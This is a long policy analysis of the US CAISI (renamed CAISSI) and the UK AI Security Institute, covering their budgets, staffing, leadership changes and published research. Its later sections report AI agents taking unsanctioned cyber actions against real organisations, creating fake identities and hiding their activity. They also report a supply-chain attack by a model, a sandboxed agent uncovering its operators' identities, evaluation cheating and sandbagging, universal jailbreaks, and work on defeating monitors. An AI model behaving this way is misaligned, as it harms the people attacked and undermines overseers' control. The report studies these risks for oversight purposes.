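Testers can demonstrate a cyber risk directly by giving a model a simulated network and watching whether it breaks in. They can demonstrate parts of loss of control in the same way, for example by testing whether a model copies itself to another machine or disables the software that monitors it. The full danger is harder to show because it depends on what a model would do outside the test and whether people could stop it, and the worst cases involve systems more capable than any yet built. An official could therefore exclude the subject as speculative or keep it by pointing to the parts that can be tested. Biden's memorandum had avoided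 this argument by naming "system autonomy" as something to test for, and Kyle had avoided it by raising human control in his Munich speech. The US now left the question to whoever ran the center.

By autumn 2026 the risk was much easier to demonstrate, because AI agents had hacked real organisations during tests. In October the center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take actions that nobody told them to take. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the practices as covering agents that undermine the rules or safeguards meant to keep them within a task or to preserve human oversight, which amounts to loss of control without using the term. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying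 the government. The NSA (2026) issued them through its own security center for AI, so the work now had official support beyond NIST.

NIST said the document came from the Action Plan's instruction on incidents. More than 400 people had joined its workshop on the subject in May, and in November it published a summary and a list of next steps. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that a failing agent may act faster than people can respond. NIST plans to update its main guide to handling cyber incidents and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The separate part would matter because a system that is secure against hackers can still cause harm on its own.

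The center does work on loss of control, but it came to the subject mostly through emergency planning, and this job is narrower than the one Biden gave it. The October practices describe how a developer should respond after an agent has escaped its limits during training or evaluation. They do not commit the center to testing, before a model's release, how likely the model is to escape them. Lutnick did not ask for such a test, although his wording would allow one and, after 2026, it would be difficult to argue that the risk cannot be demonstrated.

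### From CAISI to CAISSI

The center's latest name comes from a government-wide change in vocabulary. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that Americans should call it "super intelligence". A week later he signed the order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

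Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and official communications, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. They do not have to revise old regulations, contracts or historical documents. Trump defined the new term to cover the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever it can avoid them.

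*Super intelligence*, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, had its new title by the following afternoon. By 12 October, the Singaporean news broadcaster CNA was referring to the center as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department seems to have announced the change with a statement like Lutnick's of June 2025. NIST's list of news items from mid-November uses the new name for the October incident practices and the old one for earlier work. The renaming went further than the order required. Swapping one term for the other would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also puts innovation before standards, and its abbreviation sounds much like the old one.

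The remit stayed the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six tasks of June 2025 in the same order and nearly the same words, with "SI" wherever Lutnick had "AI". The center must still focus on "demonstrable risks" and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The only other difference in the tasks is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", where the 2025 text named the Information Technology Laboratory. NIST may have made that edit before Trump's June 2026 order. The page also refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump called the Department of War in that order, so NIST seems to have quickly replaced one term without reconsidering the center's purpose.

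The center also continued to publish guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "SI-driven uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The center's page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI, which the order allows for older documents.

The center's relationship with the White House changed that autumn. CNA reported that White House officials planned to take over three of its senior staff, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). But Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months before CNA's report, so this shift began well before the new name. The Associated Press still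 called it the "US center for AI safety" in its headline, 17 months after Lutnick had removed "safety" from the name.

Reactions to the new term were mostly about AI in general. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) argued that a new label would not address the public's worries, citing a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. It also warned of confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at every mental task, which no existing model does. Trump's definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so a reader who sees that the center has evaluated an "SI system" could mistake it for a machine smarter than any human.

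The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adopted the term when it renamed its own AI policy programme. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond wrote that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, while super intelligence refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. His reason for using a separate term does not fit Trump's order, which tells agencies to use one term for both.

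The definition could still change. In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Dickey stressed that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone "for now". Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the current one. If Congress chose something like Hammond's, and NIST left the center's page as it is, the six tasks would apply only to the most capable agents. The center would then have no written instruction to examine a cheap foreign chatbot for backdoors, which is one of the main jobs Lutnick gave it.

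## Staff, money and leadership

Lutnick gave the US center more tasks in June 2025, but according to public figures it had around 30 people in mid-2026, about as many as before the change. It had between $10 million and $15 million a year, while the UK institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Both bodies changed leaders in 2026, and the US center had three heads between April and July.

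### The UK institute's budget

Press reports give different sums for the UK institute's funding, mostly because they mix yearly amounts with totals. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) recorded "a total of £240 million continued investment" in the institute. This money is part of the department's research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 and averages £60 million a year. The AI Security Institute's website gives a slightly higher figure of £66 million per financial year.

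In September 2026 a columnist in Mint cited both figures, describing them as a £240 million grant and a yearly budget of £66 million. Adding them together would count some of the money twice, because the institute was still quoting £66 million in June 2026, after the first of the four years had begun.

The difference between £60 million and £66 million is harder to explain. The institute may face a cut of about 9% before inflation, or the £66 million may include money from outside the research budget, in which case its funding is flat. Either way, the government has promised the institute steady funding until 2030, which is unusual security for a young research team, but has not promised growth.

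The largest reported figure is £360 million, from a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, which gives no period for it. The £100 million that Sunak gave the Taskforce in 2023 and the £240 million from DSIT add up to £340 million, and another year at £66 million would make £406 million, so neither total matches. The £360 million is best read as a rough total over several years.

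The institute also advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power. That figure is the value of the national supercomputing programmes it can use, so it is not part of the institute's budget either. The access is still an advantage, because testers need a lot of computing power to run a model through thousands of attempts at a task. The institute can also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

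### The US center's budget

The American figures are easier to reconcile. Congress appropriates about $10 million a year for the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on a news site about AI, also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies update their technology. The center receives the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million for 2026. Reports that give $10 million count only the appropriation.

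The loan is temporary, so the center cannot safely use it to hire permanent staff. Bills before Congress would raise the center's funding, but none had passed by July.

The 2026 reports show that the center's appropriation stayed at $10 million through 2026 while its work on foreign models and AI incidents expanded. None of them gives the center's budget under Biden, so it is unclear from these reports whether its funding rose or fell when Lutnick renamed it.

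The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) put the center's funding at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times as much as the center. Both are right, depending on which figures are compared. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, the UK institute's £60 million is $80 million, eight times the center's $10 million appropriation. The higher UK figure of £66 million is $88 million, nearly six times the center's $15 million total with the loan included.

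### Staff numbers

The UK institute had two dozen researchers in early 2024. That May the House of Commons science committee praised its "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, according to Research Professional News. In its later annual report, DSIT counted "over a 100 technical staff". The team at least quadrupled in about two years, but without a headcount from February 2025, it is unclear how much of the growth came after the renaming.

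The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which probably refers to the same technical staff. The institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its full headcount must be higher. A ministerial answer from February 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, mentions "roughly 200 officials", but that number covers both the institute and the department's whole AI policy directorate, so the later figure of 100 doesn't show that the institute halved.

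The only direct count of the US center's staff is "more than two dozen staffers" in Washington and San Francisco, from a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted in February 2025. For 2026, the only evidence is Transformer's statement that the UK institute had more than three times the center's staff. That would mean about 30 people at the center if Transformer was counting the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff, and possibly a few more if it was counting everyone.

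The table sets out the nearest figures to three dates for each body.

| Body and date | Staff | Money | Head | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before February 2025 | Two dozen researchers (early 2024) | £100m in total for the Taskforce (2023) | Ian Hogarth, chair | UK government documents, 2023 and 2024 |
| UK, end of 2025 | Over 100 technical staff (year to March 2026) | About £66m a year, all purposes | Adam Beaumont, interim director | DSIT; AI Security Institute |
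| UK, late 2026 | No newer count | £60m a year on average to 2029–30, research budget only | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | DSIT |
| US, before June 2025 | More than two dozen, all staff (February 2025) | No figure | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | Awesome Capital |
| US, end of 2025 | No count | About $10m for 2026, appropriation only | No permanent director named | The Indian Express |
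| US, late 2026 | About 30, inferred from a ratio (July 2026) | $10m appropriation, plus about $5m a year from the loan | Arvind Raman, acting director | Transformer; Associated Press |

### Four heads of the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 February that neither the center nor its parent agency had a permanent head. Kelly wrote in a farewell post that no other group in the US government could match the center's technical skill.

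Staff then faced possible mass dismissals at NIST. One critic told Fortune that the government was at risk of "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". Fortune published before anyone knew the outcome, and the later reports do not show whether the center lost anyone. Its size in 2026 suggests that it either avoided the worst of the cuts or replaced the people it lost.

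The next director named in the reports is Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, who became director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The Commerce Department said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it decided not to go ahead with his appointment. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the decision.

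Other accounts do give a reason. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Transformer also reported that the White House had intervened to remove him, partly because of its hostility to the company. The department's version explains only the timing of the decision, so it does not contradict these reports. But it makes the episode sound like an ordinary change of candidate, and it is hard to see why a department would drop a new director within a week without outside pressure.

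Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July, after three months. NDTV noted that the administration did not disclose why.

Arvind Raman then became acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June and took on the center within three weeks. He still held both posts in November. While this arrangement lasts, the center has a part-time head who also has to run a large measurement agency.

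### The plan to move three officials

In October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the story, the three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information did not name the three officials. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

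About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. The invitation therefore came in or around April, when Burns was removed and Fall arrived. No report links these events, but the timing means Fall probably never had sole charge of the center.

Four weeks later, the Associated Press described a looser, informal reporting arrangement and did not mention a transfer. The formal move may not have happened by then, or the two accounts may describe different stages of one plan.

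Critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The testing team would lose three of its most experienced people, about a tenth of a staff of 30. The loss would be small if they kept doing the center's work from another building. But if the White House gave them other duties, the center would lack much of its senior staff as well as a permanent director.

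### New directors at the UK institute

The UK institute also changed leaders, but it kept more of its senior team. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, became interim director. His appointment, seven months after the renaming, fits the new emphasis on security, but his senior colleagues had joined before the name changed. Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at major AI companies, was chief scientist. Chris Summerfield, who had joined in 2024 to lead the work on societal impacts, was now research director, which is evidence against the view that the institute had lost interest in that subject.

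Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, took a second job in August 2025 as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) stated that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. This gave the institute direct access to the Prime Minister but left Leung less time to lead its technical work.

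Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, but continued to advise the institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

By then Henry de Zoete was director. Nate Burnikell had joined him as a second director by the end of November, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the institute's behalf. So between June and November 2026 the institute replaced its interim director and lost its chief technology officer.

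Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in the summer of 2026 and moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The AI Taskforce is also there. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked ministers to make sure the institute kept its momentum, according to Computer Weekly.

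One small sign of disruption is a slow reply to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and jobs. Its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the request had not been confirmed until that week, and that the institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The delay coincided with the move and the change of director, but Byrne did not give a cause, and slow replies to committees are common enough in government.

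### Pay, conflicts of interest and turnover

Government testers need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people can earn far more by building them. Apart from its senior leaders, the UK institute pays its staff up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reported that recruitment was a challenge and that many of the staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars. It also reported that some described their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not plan to stay for a whole career, so the institute has to keep hiring to remain the same size.

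The UK institute's hiring is probably limited by how many experts will accept its pay, not by its total budget. If 100 technical staff all earned its top salary of £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its £66 million budget. The US center could not afford 100 people at that salary, because they would cost $19.5 million, more than its entire budget even with the loan.

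Still, Transformer described the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and named its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But he illustrates the other difficulty with recruitment, that the best-qualified testers often come from the companies whose models they will test.

The two governments handled this differently. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value then rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion, and Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. A rule about shares lets the institute hire an expert and remove the financial interest. Selling shares would not have helped Burns, because by most accounts the objection was to where he had worked. A government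 can reasonably keep someone who has just left a company away from tests of its models without removing him from office. The reports attribute Burns's removal to the quarrel with Anthropic and mention no worry that he would go easy on its models.

Nobody has shown that the leadership changes made either body's tests worse. Two sources told Transformer in July that the center was continuing its testing and research as before. In June, while Fall was still director, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, so his departure cannot have been the cause. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has experienced departures", but it described only those of Burns and Fall.

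## What the UK institute has tested and published since

Since it was renamed the AI Security Institute, the UK institute has published on more subjects. Its work on loss of control and cybersecurity has grown most. It has also continued to research how AI affects people, although ministers barely mentioned that subject in February 2025. Crime was the clearest addition to the remit that month, but the institute has published very little on it.

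### Counting the posts by subject

The AI Security Institute's blog is the most complete public list of its work. By 26 October 2026 it had 97 posts, 25 from before the institute was renamed and 72 from after. The table sorts them by subject, based on each post's title and one-line summary, and counts each post once. The last row holds posts on testing methods, software, partnerships and the institute itself, and posts that cover several subjects. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend.

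| Subject | February 2024 to 14 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 | 18 |
| Cyber | 1 | 9 |
| Societal impacts | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemical and biological | 1 | 2 |
| Methods, organisation or several subjects | 19 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The later period lasted 20 months and the earlier one 12, so small differences between them mean little. Posts on chemistry and biology stayed at about one a year. Posts on societal impacts rose from two a year to about five, and those on loss of control from one a year to almost one a month. No subject had fewer posts in the later period, but societal impacts made up a smaller share of the single-subject posts, eight of 46 compared with two of six before.

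Five of the 18 posts under loss of control also concern hacking, such as those on agents that attacked systems they had not been told to attack. Counting these five as cyber would give 13 posts for loss of control and 14 for cyber, so it is safer to treat the two as roughly equal. The counts also understate the institute's early testing, because it then reported its tests in cyber, biology and other fields together, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

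None of the 97 titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. The institute published its 2024 study of biased career advice as part of a longer document and never in a separate post.

A count of blog posts can't show where the institute spends its time, because much of its testing is confidential. For example, the institute later summarised a large amount of laboratory research in biology that had never appeared on the blog. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many staff work on each subject or how often a finding led a developer to change a model. Posts on a subject are good evidence that the institute still works on it, but the institute may also still be working on subjects it no longer posts about.

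### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the institute's first broad public account of its results. It drew on two years of tests, enough to compare successive generations of models. The figures below come from DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

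| Test | Success about 2023 | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Tasks a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% | Over 60% |

In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that calls for up to ten years of experience.

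In biology, the institute tested whether AI gives beginners skills that only trained specialists used to have. It found that non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That ratio could describe a rise from 1% to 5% or a much more alarming one from 15% to 75%. Writing a plan is also easier than carrying it out. The institute's other studies partly answer this objection, because they found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Models were also more useful than PhD-level experts for working out why an experiment had failed.

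The institute tested self-replication by breaking the process into separate tasks and measuring how models did on each in a controlled environment, so a model that passes most of the tasks may still fail at the whole process. Transformer reported that models struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had seen none try to do so spontaneously.

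To test safeguards, the institute looks for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. Between one generation of models and the next, the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, which DSIT described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But they found one for every system they tested. Protection varied widely between companies, mostly according to how much effort each had put into it.

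Several hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle for a casual user but a small one for a determined group, and it matters less if a computer can do the searching. Two months after the report, the AI Security Institute announced that it had built an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 40-fold figure measures how well safeguards resisted human testers and doesn't show how well they would resist such an attack.

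According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute also reported on people who ask chatbots for political information or emotional support, and on the early use of AI agents in finance. A narrow security body could have left out these topics, which are close to the "psychological harm" that the February 2025 texts neither kept nor excluded.

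### Simulated attacks on networks

The institute's cyber results became outdated fastest. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to under five months, and later models improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

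Short puzzles had become a poor test of models this capable, so the institute built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must carry out many steps in order. An early mistake can block every later step, as it can for a human intruder. The institute first tested seven models on the ranges. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the ranges.

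Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how often it will. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). Success in a simulation also doesn't show how the model would fare against a company whose security staff noticed the attack and responded.

Other posts suggest that scores like these can be too low. Evaluators usually cap how much computing a model may use on each attempt, but an attacker with enough money has no reason to keep to that limit. Working with Irregular, a security company, the institute found that models succeeded more often on cyber tasks when the cap was higher. It later reported that raising the cap also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

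The scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have, so evaluators have to read records of what it did before they can trust its score. The institute was already publishing software for reading such records, which helps explain why so many of its posts fall in the "methods" row.

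The institute also tracked how quickly these abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once people have copied such a model, its developer can't withdraw it or reliably stop them from removing its safeguards. Through most of 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. In mid-2026 AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill that a company keeps behind safeguards today may be available without them in about half a year.

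Most of this work measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but the institute has also studied defence. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber authority, on how defenders can use advanced AI. It also ran frontier models on its own research platform to look for badly configured cloud services.

### Agents that acted without instructions

When the Trends Report came out, the government stressed that signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments and that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but that reassurance held for only about seven months.

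During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took what the AI Security Institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Eastern Eye, a British weekly, reported that AI systems in recent tests had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden what they were doing, all without being told to.

The agents were taking part in a hacking exercise, and an agent that attacks an outside target may be pursuing its assigned goal by any means it can find. That explanation doesn't help the people attacked, but it suggests that the cause was poor limits on how the agents pursued a task rather than some aim of their own.

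On 23 October, the institute published its own investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The institute had already tried to reproduce such behaviour safely. In simulations reported on 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

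The July incident was also a failure by the institute, whose staff had been studying this problem for months. In March 2026 they published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks for measuring whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it. In April they put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform. Despite their precautions, it worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. So the institute already knew that its test environments leaked information when, three months later, agents in one of its evaluations reached the outside world. On 1 October the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work still to do.

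To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident. It urges companies to report such events, so it would have been hard to take seriously if it had kept quiet about its own. But the incident weakens one argument for government testing, that dangerous experiments are safer when a public body runs them.

Most of the institute's other work on loss of control is about what people can do about a model that may be working against them. One study tested ten methods for detecting "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Others tested whether models used by developers for AI safety research would sabotage it. In November 2025 the institute described its alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. By mid-2026 it had a dedicated team trying to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their agents.

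The results of such tests depend heavily on what attacker the testers assume. In a case study published on 23 November 2026, the AI Security Institute showed that an evaluation's policy for selecting attacks can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. This is a problem for companies that cite tests of their monitors as evidence of safety, and it applies equally to the institute's own tests.

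This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that the institute gave up safety for security. But none of these studies addresses the different concerns that AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute raised in 2025, about military use and harms such as bias.

### Persuasion and other effects on people

The institute's largest social research study, published in *Science* in December 2025, examined political persuasion. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference than many people had feared. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

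This last finding makes the study valuable as security research, because it means that someone who wanted to influence an election wouldn't need the largest model or a file on every voter. They could train a modest model to persuade, and it would probably mislead people in the process. But the effect on an actual election could be far smaller, because participants in an experiment have agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot and most voters never will.

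Persuasion can pass as a national security subject because hostile states try to sway elections. Some of the institute's other posts are harder to fit under that heading:

- In April 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter users, which found that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic the reply is.
- In June it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages, in both text and speech.
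- In February it had worked with the government's Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks.

In its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute says it chooses risk domains that could "cause severe and widespread harm and pose threats to national security". A flattering chatbot could harm many people, but it is hard to call one a threat to national security. Either the institute applies its standard loosely, or it treats these studies as general research that doesn't have to meet that standard. Either way, staff have more freedom in what they study than the institute's name implies.

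The vocabulary did change. On the day of the renaming, Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* cited Politico's finding that the institute's website had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare. Transformer's author thought this made sense. In his view, tying ethics to safety had made it harder to act on catastrophic risks, and the new name refocused the institute on those risks.

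The published work supports what he said about catastrophic risks. The website edits were a poor guide to the institute's work on individual welfare, which includes research on sycophancy and emotional support. They were a better guide to its work on inequality. The institute has studied whether AI makes workers more productive, but none of its posts since the renaming is mainly about who gains and who loses.

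### Little published on crime

The institute has published three posts on crime. In the summer of 2025 it introduced its plans for tracking and reducing criminal misuse of AI. In December 2025 it explained how it works with the government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The third post, from early 2026, is the only one that describes a way of measuring risk, a method for testing how far text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

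That is not much from a team that ministers presented as the main new feature of the institute. There are innocent explanations. Making abuse images is a crime, so staff can't test a model's ability to do it as freely as they test its coding. The team may also be writing mainly for police and the Home Office, and a public account of which models help fraudsters most would be useful to fraudsters. It may be doing a great deal in private. But the institute's publications don't show whether the government's promise on crime has made anyone safer. Crime is the one subject on which the government promised more with the name change than the public record shows.

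### The Alignment Project

Grants are clearer evidence of the institute's priorities than its posts, because they show where money went. Before the renaming, its main grant scheme funded work on "systemic" AI safety, meaning ways to make society more resilient to AI. The scheme opened in October 2024 with awards of up to £200,000. The institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025, two months after the renaming, so ministers did not cancel the scheme. The 20 awards total at most £4 million.

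The later scheme, the Alignment Project, is much bigger. In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if the first group received all of it. The partners' contributions probably explain why the total exceeds the "more than £15 million" in grants that the institute advertises as its own.

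The blog mentions no further round of systemic safety grants up to October 2026. So the institute's grants, unlike its posts, moved away from societal questions and towards loss of control, which was missing from the February 2025 press release. Paying outside researchers makes particular sense for alignment, because the institute can measure whether a model misbehaves but nobody yet has a dependable way to prevent it, and 60 teams can try more ideas than a single team could.

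The choice also has a drawback. Universities and charities could study AI's effects on welfare or employment with modest grants, but few can match a company's resources for technical research on frontier models. A funder that wanted to fill the gaps companies leave might have divided its money more evenly. It is too early to judge the projects, which were less than a year old when the institute's directors told the Prime Minister how little anyone knew about controlling more capable systems.

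### The letter to the Prime Minister

de Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter to Andy Burnham 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. Burnham had asked for its release, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Its subject is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable one, which then designs the next, without people taking part.

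The directors argued that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. They based this on the institute's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent evaluators. Inc. Russia, a business news site, gave the main figures:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
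- Each OpenAI researcher now directs, on an average day, nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents. At the start of the year it was about half a day's worth.
- In September, the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost roughly twice as much as the researchers' pay, at the prices OpenAI charges customers and leaving out the researchers' shares.

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, adds that OpenAI's agents finish almost half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. It also cites an estimate by METR, based on companies' internal data, that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

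The amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher rose about twelvefold in a year, but METR estimates only a doubling in the rate of progress. Much of the extra work must be duplicated, wrong or unimportant, or else something other than labour is holding research back. Either would make a runaway process less likely than the twelvefold figure suggests, though a doubling is still a large change for governments that take years to pass a law.

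The directors' argument doesn't depend on full automation, which Anthropic said it had not yet seen. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. A flaw those systems miss could pass into the next generation of models, which would help build the one after. According to Politico's account, relayed by UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors also warned that the signs of self-improvement might become available only after it had begun.

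Secrecy makes this harder to monitor. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The institute was founded to do work such as testing models shortly before release, but by then these models would already have helped to build their successors.

The directors wrote of existing safety methods that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The claim is that evidence is missing, not that the methods will fail. The institute is well placed to make it, having broken the safeguards of every system in its Trends Report and seen agents escape from its own tests.

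They were much less sure about what will happen. In the conclusion Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee, they said they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Inc. Russia, the letter says that automation could noticeably speed up progress as early as 2027, but the directors conceded that they don't know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data might slow progress, as might models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their statistics come from the developers' own assessments.

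The press coverage gave that last concession too little weight. Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much of their research is automated when they are raising money, and to understate it when they are worried about regulation. The institute can't determine the real amount by testing finished models, because the evidence is inside the companies.

The institute had been moving this way for some time, though some newspapers treated the letter as a sudden alarm. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own field. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, said that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that progress had outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them. The institute proposed to help write technical standards but said it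 was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

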